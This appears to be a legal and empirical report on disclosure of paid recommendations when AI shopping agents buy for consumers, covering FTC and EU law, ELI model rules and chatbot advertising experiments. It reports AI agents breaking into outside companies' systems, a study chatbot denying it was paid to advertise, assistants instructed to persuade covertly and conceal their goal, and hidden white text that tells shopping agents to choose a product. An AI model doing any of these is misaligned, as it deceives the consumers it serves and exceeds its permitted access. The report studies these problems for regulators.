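| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms, except small firms | That an item is an advertisement, for whom, who paid and why the user sees it | Each user who sees it | Clear, in real time, with prominent marking | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
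| UK: 2024 Act | Traders | Commercial intent and payment for editorial content | Consumers | Clear | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

In coordinated cases under the EU's Directive, the maximum fine in each member state must be at least 4% of the firm's turnover in the countries concerned.

The American sanctions are weaker than they may appear. Fair (2019) explains that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court to stop an unlawful practice. The FTC also used to recover money under that section, until the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that it couldn't. A firm that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually faces an order to stop and change its practices. The FTC can seek civil penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, if a firm breaches such an order, knowingly violates a specific rule such as the one on reviews, or engages in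 conduct it knew the FTC had found unlawful in an earlier litigated case. In 2021 the agency sent more than 700 companies notices describing such conduct, including the failure to disclose unexpected material connections, so that they couldn't later claim they didn't know it was unlawful.

### The Lord & Taylor case

The FTC's 2016 action against Lord & Taylor, an American department store chain, shows how the test works when a seller hides its payments. When the company launched its Design Lab clothing collection in March 2015, it gave 50 fashion influencers the same paisley dress and paid each of them $1,000 to $4,000 to post an Instagram photo of themselves wearing it. It also paid the fashion magazine *Nylon* to run an article about the collection and post a photo of the dress.

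The influencers' contracts required them to tag Lord & Taylor's account and use the hashtag #DesignLab, but didn't require them to disclose the payment. The company approved the posts in advance, and none of them mentioned that it had supplied the dress or paid for the post. It also approved *Nylon*'s article and post, which had no disclosure either. According to the FTC's complaint, the influencers' posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users over two days, and the dress soon sold out.

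In its three-count complaint, the FTC alleged that Lord & Taylor had falsely presented the influencers' posts as independent opinions, failed to disclose that it had paid the influencers and given them free dresses, and falsely presented *Nylon*'s coverage as the magazine's own view.

To win a contested case, the FTC would have had to satisfy each part of the 1983 test. The posts were likely to mislead because they looked like ordinary photographs of people in dresses they had chosen themselves. A reasonable follower could see the tag and the hashtag, but these only identified the brand, and people often tag the makers of clothes they have bought. The connection was material because followers would give less weight to a fashion influencer's opinion if they knew about a $4,000 fee.

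The FTC needed proof of the payments and of Lord & Taylor's role. The contracts and the company's approval of the posts supplied that proof, which nobody could have obtained by studying the photographs. The FTC didn't need evidence that any of the influencers disliked the dress. It also didn't need to trace a single sale to a post, so the fact that the dress sold out was useful background and not an element of the case.

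No court ruled on the FTC's allegations, because Lord & Taylor settled without admitting or denying them. The FTC made the settlement final in May 2016. The order prohibits the company from presenting paid endorsers as independent and requires it to tell endorsers about their duty to disclose, monitor their posts and keep records. The company paid no fine. The influencers' fees totaled between $50,000 and $200,000, so a company that cared only about money might have considered the campaign a success even after the settlement. Repeating it would have been much more expensive, because the order exposed Lord & Taylor to civil penalties for each violation.

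### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Act would keep the Directive's provisions on misleading omissions and its list of banned practices, so sellers would still have to disclose paid editorial content and paid rankings. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 national versions of the rules. It would also cover ordinary shops, so Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call its title a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

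EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the proposed act article by article. The proposal's main change for hidden sponsorship concerns influencers, who would have to disclose commercial intent in every communication, using the word "advertisement" or the phrase "commercial collaboration". On platforms that the Digital Services Act covers, they would also have to use the platform's own declaration tool. Brands would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they pay comply.

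Lord & Taylor's campaign would clearly have broken these rules. Each of the 50 posts would have needed one of the two prescribed terms, and the company itself would have been in breach because its contract required a hashtag but no disclosure. The regulator would also have an easier job than the FTC did, because EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that any breach of the chapter containing the influencer rules would be unfair in itself. The regulator would not need to argue about whether followers had understood the hashtag.

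The proposal would do less about the fryer review page. It defines influencer marketing as the work of traders who use their popularity among their audience to promote products in exchange for payment. A well-known reviewer would fit that definition, but an obscure site that gets its readers from search engines might not. In that case, the site would remain subject to the older rules on commercial intent and paid editorial content, which don't prescribe any wording.

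Fines could also rise under a companion proposal on enforcement. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements that affect much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine from national authorities would still have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that the Commission's plans would give consumers "clear rights" when an AI agent buys on their behalf. The announcement groups these rights with easier subscription cancellation and access to human customer service, and lists the influencer rules separately. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

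None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still change the text. Pliauškaitė wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December that it was unclear how they would shape it. The new duties would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, so even if Parliament and the Council agreed in 2027, influencers and brands wouldn't have to comply until 2028.

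## Does the law cover a message that only software reads?

When the review site's agent recommends a fryer to a buyer agent without disclosing its commission, there may be no human reader to mislead. American and European law probably still apply if the buyer agent is shopping for an ordinary consumer, because a person ends up paying for the fryer. But this is mainly legal scholars' reading of rules written for human audiences. The law is clearer about the sender, since US and UK officials have said that a firm is responsible for what its AI agents do.

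### Whose purchase and whose knowledge

If a human assistant buys a fryer on an employer's instructions, the law treats the purchase as the employer's. It also generally treats the employer as knowing whatever the assistant learned while doing the job. Lawyers call this attribution. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in the traditional legal sense. Attributing its acts to the person or company it acts for therefore needs a separate justification.

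The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit body that drafts proposals for European law, published the interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* in 2023. The report examines whether EU consumer law would still work if people bought things through "digital assistants", a term that includes buyer agents. Its Principle 1 is that everything an assistant does counts as an act of the consumer who deployed it.

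ELI thinks this is fair only if the consumer keeps control. People should be able to set the assistant's criteria, switch it off, and approve or stop a purchase before it binds them. ELI prefers a right to stop the purchase over a requirement to approve it. For example, a phone notification would tell the person that the assistant is about to buy a fryer, and the contract would become binding unless the person stopped it within a short time.

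If the assistant's acts are the consumer's acts, then a purchase through an assistant is an ordinary consumer purchase, and the shop has all its usual duties (Principle 2). These include giving information before the sale, even if the assistant could have found it itself (Principle 3). ELI relies on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a person's status as a consumer doesn't depend on what they know, including *Costea* (2015), where the borrower was a practising lawyer. The court wasn't considering software, so ELI itself extended the reasoning from a knowledgeable person to a person with knowledgeable software. That seems reasonable, since the same shop also sells to people who have no assistant.

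Attributing knowledge is harder. Suppose the review site's agent discloses its commission in a data field, and the buyer agent never mentions it to its principal. If the agent's knowledge counts as the principal's, the person is treated as informed even though they never saw the disclosure. ELI would soften this result by having the information that a trader must provide go to the consumer as well as the assistant, perhaps along with the notification. Anything the assistant found by itself would count as the consumer's knowledge only if the consumer could look it up, for example in a log. But ELI had the shop in mind, and a review site isn't a party to the sale.

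ELI's members adopted a full set of Model Rules, with 25 articles, on 15 April 2025, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The interim report had attributed even wholly unanticipated purchases to the consumer, who would then have to seek compensation from the assistant's provider. Article 22 of the Model Rules instead limits attribution when an assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect of it, as the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains. Someone who asked for an air fryer under $120 and got a $3,000 oven could presumably rely on that article. But an assistant influenced by a hidden commission would typically buy a decent fryer within the budget, so the purchase would stand.

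At the same webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University asked whether the limit was fair to traders, who can't foresee that a customer's assistant will malfunction. Tang also doubted that ELI's approach, which treats assistants as tools, really differs from agency law.

Neither ELI text is binding. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, completed in July 2024, is binding only in countries that enact it. Its subjects include attribution and unexpected actions, according to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025) in *The Role of Soft Law in Digital Regulation*. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) finds that existing EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. It is also unclear whether an agent can validly click the button that commits a consumer to pay. Busch and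 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell both helped lead ELI's project, so their works are not independent support for its conclusions.

American consumer law has a similar gap. *Consumer Agents* (2026) argues that the law's core framework is out of date because it directly polices an adversarial relationship between a business and a consumer. A buyer agent stands between the two. The FTC could avoid this problem in many purchases because the agent passes the endorsement on to the person. If the agent asks for approval and explains that an appliance review site ranked a fryer first, the person has received the site's recommendation without the fact that would have made it less persuasive. If the agent instead bought the fryer under a standing instruction and gave no reasons, the FTC would need some theory of attribution.

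### What it means to mislead a model

The American test for deception refers to a consumer acting reasonably and the European one to the average consumer, but a language model is neither. A regulator could apply these tests to a conversation between agents either by asking how a person would have understood it or by testing how buyer agents respond to it.

The law is simple to apply if the test is how a human would read the message. An investigator takes the transcript in which the review site's agent praises the fryer and asks whether a reasonable person would think the reviewer was independent. ELI favours keeping the existing standard. It treats the choice to act through an assistant as the consumer's informed decision, and it expects developers to design assistants around the information that the law already requires traders to give.

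An investigator could test the agents with an experiment, running a popular buyer agent 100 times on the original conversation and 100 times with one added sentence about the commission. If the agent picks the fryer 70 times without the sentence and 45 times with it, the omission affected its choices. The test wouldn't show whether the agent chose better with the sentence, because it might be overreacting to the word "commission".

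If the added sentence made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret. The agent may have assumed from the start that the site earned commissions, in which case the omission misled nobody. Or the agent may ignore commissions that its principal would care about. In that second case, the omission could still be deceptive on the human reading, since the legal question is whether the fact matters to consumers.

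The results would also apply only to one version of one model, with one set of instructions. An update by the model's developer could make a lawful sales message unlawful even though the seller hadn't changed it. A large penalty would be hard to justify in that case.

The human reading is therefore more practical for hidden payments, but it fails for techniques that work only on machines, such as Busch's example of changes to an image that people can't see but that alter how an AI system classifies it. A reasonable person looking at an altered photograph of a fryer would see an ordinary fryer. Busch also thinks agents may resist countdown timers and buttons that shame people for declining an offer, but calls this benefit plausible but unproven because research on whether language models share human decision biases is inconclusive.

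Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, if a seller directs a practice mainly at one group, such as children, the agency judges the practice from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. The EU's Directive has a similar provision. A regulator could argue that a seller agent's messages are directed at people who shop through AI agents, and should be judged by what those people reasonably expect. Many of them probably expect their agent to find out when a reviewer has a financial interest.

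This rule is of limited help. The group still has to consist of consumers, so the rule doesn't make the buyer agent part of the audience. A seller could also use the rule in its defence, because the policy statement judges advertising aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By analogy, the review site could argue that its audience was unusually well equipped, because any competent agent could have read the site's affiliate policy in a second. The natural reply is ELI's Principle 3, under which a trader's duty to inform doesn't shrink when the customer's software is good at research. But ELI was interpreting European law, and the FTC doesn't have to follow it.

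### When the agent sees through the omission

A capable buyer agent could weaken its principal's legal claim by protecting the principal from a hidden commission. Suppose the review site's agent recommends a $110 fryer without disclosing its commission, and a better model costs $89. The buyer agent checks the site's terms, discovers the commission and buys the $89 fryer. The principal then has no claim because they haven't lost anything.

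If the agent discovers the commission and buys the $110 fryer anyway, the person is $21 worse off, but the omission arguably didn't cause the loss, because the agent chose with full information. ELI concludes that a consumer seeking compensation under the EU's Directive may be unable to prove that the trader's conduct caused the loss if the assistant filled in what the trader had left out. Any remaining complaint would be against the assistant's provider.

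The trader's duty would still apply. ELI stresses that regulators and consumer groups could still act against the trader, partly because the trader also deals with people who have no assistant. The Directive doesn't mention assistants, and ELI recommends that it state explicitly that authorities can penalise a trader whose attempt to deceive fails only because the customer used one.

In the United States, individuals can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. They can sue under state consumer protection statutes, but many of these require that the deception caused a loss, so the same difficulty would arise there.

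A buyer agent's log could decide such a case. It would show whether the agent opened the review site's affiliate policy before it chose, which could help either the buyer or the site. As agents get better at research, fewer buyers will have losses they can trace to a hidden payment, so deterrence will depend more on public authorities. Those authorities would first have to learn about conversations between agents that no consumer saw or complained about.

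### A disclosure that software can find

The FTC wrote the "clear and conspicuous" standard in its Endorsement Guides for human readers, but people and software can miss different disclosures. A person could overlook a disclosure in grey type at the foot of a review, while a buyer agent that reads the full review would process it. But an agent that gets its recommendation through a direct data connection may never load the page with the disclosure, however large the type.

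Busch describes this as a general problem for EU consumer law, much of which assumes that someone is looking at a screen. Agents that operate a browser still encounter buttons and banners, but those that exchange data through a standard protocol don't, so a trader dealing with them can't comply with a rule about screen design. Busch raises the possibility of functional equivalents, such as a software interface for withdrawing from a contract alongside the withdrawal button the law already requires.

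The "clear and conspicuous" requirement might already call for a machine-readable disclosure. The best argument for this reading starts from the rule that a disclosure must take the same form as the endorsement. If the review site's agent sends its recommendation as structured data, a notice that exists only on a web page is in a different form. This reading also fits the requirement's purpose, because a disclosure can't inform a recipient that can't find it.

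The Guides don't mention data fields, but their wording suggests that a code in one would not count as disclosure. They refer to what ordinary consumers can understand, and most people wouldn't understand the code. If the buyer agent read the field but didn't pass it on, the consumer would learn nothing from it. A cautious seller could avoid the issue by having its agent write "we earn a commission if you buy this fryer" in the same message as the recommendation, since both a language model and a person reading the transcript would understand it.

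The European Law Institute (ELI) would require mandatory information to be machine-readable as well as intelligible to a person. This follows from Principle 4 of its interim report, that traders shouldn't put up unjustified barriers to digital assistants. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, which requires online services to publish their restrictions on users in a machine-readable format. ELI would also change the law on standard contract terms. If a consumer bought through an assistant, terms that the trader didn't supply in machine-readable form wouldn't bind the consumer unless they had a chance to review them before the contract took effect.

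That is a strong incentive, because a shop that ignored it might be unable to rely on its own terms. A review site has no contract with the buyer, so it has no obvious equivalent incentive. ELI also recognises that small firms could struggle with the cost of adapting to every assistant's technical specifications, and says the right to use an assistant shouldn't burden them unreasonably.

### Rules about AI that protect only people

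Some laws already require AI systems to identify themselves. The main ones concern human audiences, and none of them requires anyone to disclose payment, so they don't provide a ready-made basis for a duty between agents.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, covers the use of a bot to communicate or interact online with "another person". ELI summarises it as requiring anyone who does so to disclose clearly and conspicuously that it is a bot. As enacted, the statute was narrower than that summary and applied only when someone meant to deceive the other person about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A buyer agent isn't a person, though a lawyer could argue that the bot is interacting with the person or company behind the agent. Even then, it would be difficult to show that anyone meant to hide the bot's identity from a human who wasn't in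 the conversation.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also focuses on humans. Its first paragraph covers AI systems intended to interact directly with natural persons (human beings, not companies). Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A seller agent built only to talk to other agents would fall outside the paragraph.

Another paragraph of Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificially generated, in a machine-readable format. This duty comes closer to covering a message that only software reads because it doesn't depend on who receives the output. It also shows that EU lawmakers were willing to require a label for software to read. But a buyer agent would learn nothing about payment from the mark.

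ELI's Principle 5 would go beyond California's law by requiring a seller's assistant to reveal itself to consumers and a consumer's assistant to reveal itself to traders. ELI would put the duty on the companies that design assistants, because consumers often won't know which traders their assistant is dealing with. As a side effect, a site that knows its visitor is a buyer agent could show it different text, which is how the proposed brand cards would work. Principle 4 might provide a remedy, since ELI also says traders generally shouldn't treat consumers who use assistants differently from those who don't. On that reading, a publisher that inserted advertising only for a consumer's agent would have to justify the difference, though ELI doesn't discuss such a case.

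### Business buyers

Suppose a restaurant chain uses an AI agent to buy 40 commercial fryers, and an equipment review site's agent hides its commission. The chain has less legal protection than the household buyer, even though more money is at stake.

The rules on hidden advertising in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protect only consumers. A separate directive from 2006 protects businesses against misleading advertising. It has no list of automatically unlawful practices, so the chain couldn't rely on a ban on undisclosed paid editorial. It would have to argue that the message was likely to deceive its recipients and affect their economic behaviour. That again raises the question of what it means to mislead a model, and the chain wouldn't have the benefit of consumer law's strong presumption that the buyer is the weaker party.

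One European rule may fit business buyers better. Under Article 6 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, online commercial communications must be clearly identifiable as such, and so must the person or firm on whose behalf they are made. The article isn't limited to consumers and doesn't specify a human reader. On a literal reading, the equipment site's agent would have to identify its paid recommendation as promotion and name the manufacturer behind it. But the drafters were thinking of emails and web pages, and a court could decide that "clearly identifiable" means identifiable to people.

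In the United States, the FTC has used Section 5 to protect small businesses as well as individuals, but a large chain would more likely rely on contract and fraud law. Silence about a commission usually isn't fraud by itself, but it can be if the speaker had a duty to disclose or told a misleading half-truth. For example, a site that sells its rankings would be taking a risk if it said "We tested 30 fryers and have no favourites."

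Businesses can also protect themselves by contract, for example by letting their purchasing agents deal only with seller agents whose operators have promised to disclose payments. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* may provide standard wording. This joint project with UNCITRAL covers sales between businesses as well as sales to consumers, and is due to run until March 2027. Such a contract would bind only the firms that signed it, not a review site that the purchasing agent found on the open web.

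### Manipulating the buyer's agent

ELI's Principle 6 would extend consumers' existing protection against manipulation to their digital assistants. ELI thinks the present Directive covers a practice that would have impaired a person's decision, even if an assistant made the decision instead. A practice aimed specifically at software might fall outside it, so ELI recommends clarifying several definitions, including "undue influence".

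An unlabelled brand card could mislead a person who read it, so on ELI's reasoning the Directive should also apply when a consumer's agent reads it. A regulator would have more trouble applying a law about human decisions to white text on a white background that instructs shopping assistants to choose one fryer, because a person who saw the instruction would probably ignore it.

To deal with this, draft Article 22c in the interim report would forbid traders to use their online interfaces in a way that could "impair the ability of a digital assistant to make an autonomous and informed decision". The hidden order clearly fits this wording. A hidden commission might fit as well, because an agent that doesn't know about a reviewer's commission is arguably not making an informed decision. Because the draft says "could", a regulator wouldn't have to prove that any agent had changed its choice.

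A court might not read the draft so broadly. ELI's examples of manipulation are prompt injections and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make an AI system misclassify things). Both interfere with how a system processes information, while the review site has only withheld information. The draft also applies to a trader's own interface, so it would cover the review site's agent if the site counted as a trader, but perhaps not the manufacturer, which paid the commission but ran no interface.

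Article 22c was a suggested amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive, and the European Law Institute (ELI) moved on to its full Model Rules in 2025. ELI explained at its webinar that, under Article 15 of those rules, suppliers of digital assistants must warn their users about any problematic trading partners they become aware of. A supplier that discovered a review site was giving its assistants hidden instructions would presumably have to warn users. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who spoke at the webinar, welcomed the project but warned that some provisions might go too far and discourage innovation.

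EU lawmakers could still take up these ideas. According to Osborne Clarke (2025), the Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act asked about contracts that AI assistants make with varying degrees of autonomy. For now, the closest binding rule aimed at AI is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. Busch calls it comparatively vague and notes that its application to shopping agents is untested. The article protects people from AI, so it is an awkward basis for protecting one AI system from another.

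### Who answers for the seller's agent

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, has rejected the general idea behind one defence a fryer maker might raise, that it never told its agent to hide anything and the model simply left the payment out. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that existing product liability and consumer protection law should be tried before Congress writes new law for AI agents, and he criticised companies for using human-sounding language about agents to avoid liability. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, and said nobody in that situation would ask "what do we do about the tool?"

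These remarks are one official's statement of enforcement policy, and they were about security rather than advertising. AI agents had recently broken into outside companies' systems, and within days news outlets were reporting an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Ferguson's reasoning still applies easily to advertising, because Section 5 doesn't require the FTC to prove that a firm intended to deceive anyone. By contrast, Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that the main US computer crime statute requires a person to access a system intentionally, which is hard to apply when an agent chose to do so.

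Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that firms will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied, and even calls this a de facto federal standard. This is a prediction about what investigators will ask for, and no rule yet requires such logs. In a hidden advertising case, the logs could serve as evidence, as the influencers' contracts did in the Lord & Taylor case. A logged instruction to the seller agent not to mention commissions would be strong evidence against the firm that wrote it.

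The British position is similar and more formal. The Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents in March 2026, according to Bristows' *Agentic AI and consumer protection*. TLT's *CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks* says the guidance starts from the principle that the same consumer law applies whether a customer deals with a human or an AI agent, and that a business is fully responsible for what its agent says and does, even if another company designed or supplied it. Because the guidance is about agents that deal with customers, it settles whom the regulator would pursue over the fryer maker's agent, but not whether a message to a customer's software counts as a message to the customer.

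On President Trump's orders, the FTC has been developing a policy statement on AI. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the agency, notes that a 2019 executive order required agencies to treat guidance documents as non-binding. According to Forkast, Ferguson introduced a framework on 1 July 2026 that includes a theory of "deceptive steering" by AI agents and emphasises users' reasonable expectations.

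Ferguson's record suggests that the current FTC is less likely to act against a company that sells general-purpose sales agents than against a fryer maker that uses one to pass off paid recommendations as independent advice. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in April Ferguson promised to use the agency's existing powers against AI-assisted fraud while resisting a broader role. Two years earlier, as a commissioner, he had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. The FTC cancelled the order in late 2025.

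## Do disclosures help people recognise and discount advertising?

Disclosure law rests on the assumption that people who learn about a payment will give the recommendation less weight. In experiments, most readers didn't realise that a labelled sponsored article was advertising, and about half of chatbot users missed a "Sponsored" link beside the answers. People who see a label often follow the recommendation anyway. Persuasion fell most when the disclosure quoted the instructions given to the chatbot.

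### Two ways for a disclosure to fail

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them and to judge both the product and the marketer. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) takes from this model the idea that people have to recognise an attempt to influence them before they can respond in a way that serves their own goals. Recognition depends on experience. Someone who has read dozens of affiliate reviews may suspect a commission on a page that a newcomer might take for ordinary journalism.

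A disclosure can therefore fail because people don't recognise the advertising, or because they recognise it and don't discount it. Suppose 100 people read the air fryer review, and 60 of them would buy the recommended model if they thought the reviewer was independent. A faint label might alert only 20 readers but halve their chance of buying, from 60% to 30%. Sales would fall to 54. A second label that alerted all 100 readers but cut their chance of buying only from 60% to 54% would have the same effect on sales. Making the faint label bigger would help a lot. The second label already alerts every reader, so its publisher would have to change what it discloses.

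### Sponsored articles

Years before chatbots had advertisements, researchers studied whether people recognise native advertising, paid material designed to look like a publication's own articles. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In one, people read a page with an ordinary story and a sponsored one that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The sponsored story had one of 12 labels, which differed in wording and position. Only 17 of 242 people (7%) identified it as advertising. Participants were seven times more likely to identify it if the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" instead of a term like "brand voice" or "presented by".

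The other experiment tracked people's eyes, and found that 90% of viewers looked at a label in the middle of the article, compared with 60% for one at the bottom and 40% for one at the top. Wojdynski and Evans found that these differences in attention helped explain why the label's position affected recognition. But only 17% of the participants recognised the articles as advertising. If the three groups were about the same size, 63% of participants looked at the label, so nearly half of them all looked at it without recognising the article as advertising.

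Amazeen and Wojdynski ran a larger test in early 2017 with a representative sample of 800 US adults. Most of them read an article about mobile banking that Bank of America had sponsored, and 9% of those readers recognised it as advertising. The label's wording made the most difference:

| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
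| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Small light grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The logo's effect was only marginally significant. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers asked whether there was any advertising on the page and counted only people who then explained that the article itself was advertising. Some readers could have thought the question was about banners. Even so, a better question seems very unlikely to have raised the 12% to a majority.

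Readers who recognised the advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. In a separate paper using the same data, Amazeen and Wojdynski found that recognition also led readers to mentally argue more with the article. Readers who saw the labelled article but didn't recognise it as advertising thought no worse of the publisher than people who saw the article with an ordinary banner advertisement.

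This fits Friestad and Wright's model, but the researchers could randomly assign only the labels, not recognition. The people who recognised the advertising were younger, better educated and more favourable towards journalism, and those differences might have made them more critical of a sponsored article. The experiment also measured opinions of a publisher rather than purchases, so it can't show how much less an informed reader would trust a recommendation.

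### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers and tested it on 179 people in the US. The participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. Clicking the link opened an explanation of what the chatbot was advertising and why.

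About half of the people with the labelled version said they hadn't noticed the link. In the groups with advertising, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. This confusion may explain why people who used GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, rated its answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertising than with none.

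Participants rated the labelled version lower than the unlabelled one. So the label probably made some people more sceptical, but each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 participants, and the study didn't measure what anyone bought. Tang and colleagues copied the style of existing search advertising to find out whether it would be enough, rather than looking for the best possible label.

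Only four people clicked the link. About 18 questioned the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One of them asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and the chatbot said no. A buyer agent could easily ask every seller agent it meets the same question, but it would have little reason to trust a denial unless somebody could check it.

The experimental chatbot advertised more intrusively than OpenAI says ChatGPT does. Fast Company Middle East's *You may not notice if an AI chatbot responds with ads* reports that OpenAI says ads will not alter ChatGPT's replies.

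### Choosing a book with an AI salesperson

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the choices of 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. Some used a search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

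The software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. Without any promotion, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance. The percentage above that measures the effect of the promotion.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
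| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant persuaded but concealed its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

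Replacing the search page with a conversation did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the model to persuade them raised that share to nearly three times the rate for the search page, and the difference was significant with all five models.

The labels and the warning lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Salvi and colleagues also recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so a small difference between the two samples could have hidden an effect or created one. But persuasion had raised the share about 41 points above chance. If the labels had cancelled even half of that, the share would have dropped by roughly 20 points, which the data rule out.

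Part of the problem was recognition, as only 22.3% of people in the unlabelled persuasion group reported any bias. Those who did identified the sponsored books with 80.1% accuracy. Labelling the sponsored books doubled the detection score, but only to 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the quality of the assistant's advice. The survey asked about bias and steering, so someone who had read every label and still thought the assistant was fair would have scored zero.

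Those people missed differences in how the assistants described the books. The assistants wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books far more often. This hedging predicted a sponsored choice better than any other tactic, but it may not have caused the choices, because the assistants chose their own tactics. A "Sponsored" label marks the promoted book, but shoppers can't learn from it that a lukewarm description of another book is part of the promotion too. The review site's agent could similarly disclose its commission on a $110 fryer, then describe the $89 one as adequate for occasional use.

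The models toned down these tactics when told to conceal their intent. Fewer people then noticed the steering, but fewer also chose a sponsored book. Open persuasion with labels was 14.8 points more effective than hidden persuasion.

It isn't clear that the people who followed the assistant's advice were worse off. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences among the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels from the start. For that group, the explanation must have added something to the labels, perhaps the details of what the assistant was doing or just the description of the experiment as a study of manipulation. Nobody was spending their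 own money, and people might pay more attention to a label when buying a fryer.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared disclosing what the speaker is with disclosing its goal. The experiment concerned political opinions rather than products. It ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI began to apply.

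The experiment had four steps:

1. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated their support for one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale.
2. A third of them saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card with an "AI-generated" label, followed by a banner that stayed visible during the chat. The rest saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order not to reveal its goal.
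3. Everyone had a conversation of two to six turns with the same chatbot, which argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign.
4. They rated their support again.

Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when the chatbot's instructions were shown.

Of the participants who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so its failure wasn't due to people overlooking it. They already knew what it disclosed, since even without a label at least 98% of participants realised they were talking to an AI chatbot. A disclosure that the speaker is software would probably be even less informative in a conversation between agents.

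People who saw the instructions argued with the chatbot more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also had a lower opinion of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they didn't escape the influence by leaving early. Half of the persuasive effect remained, though some of it may have been deserved, because people can reasonably change their minds when a campaigner makes a good argument.

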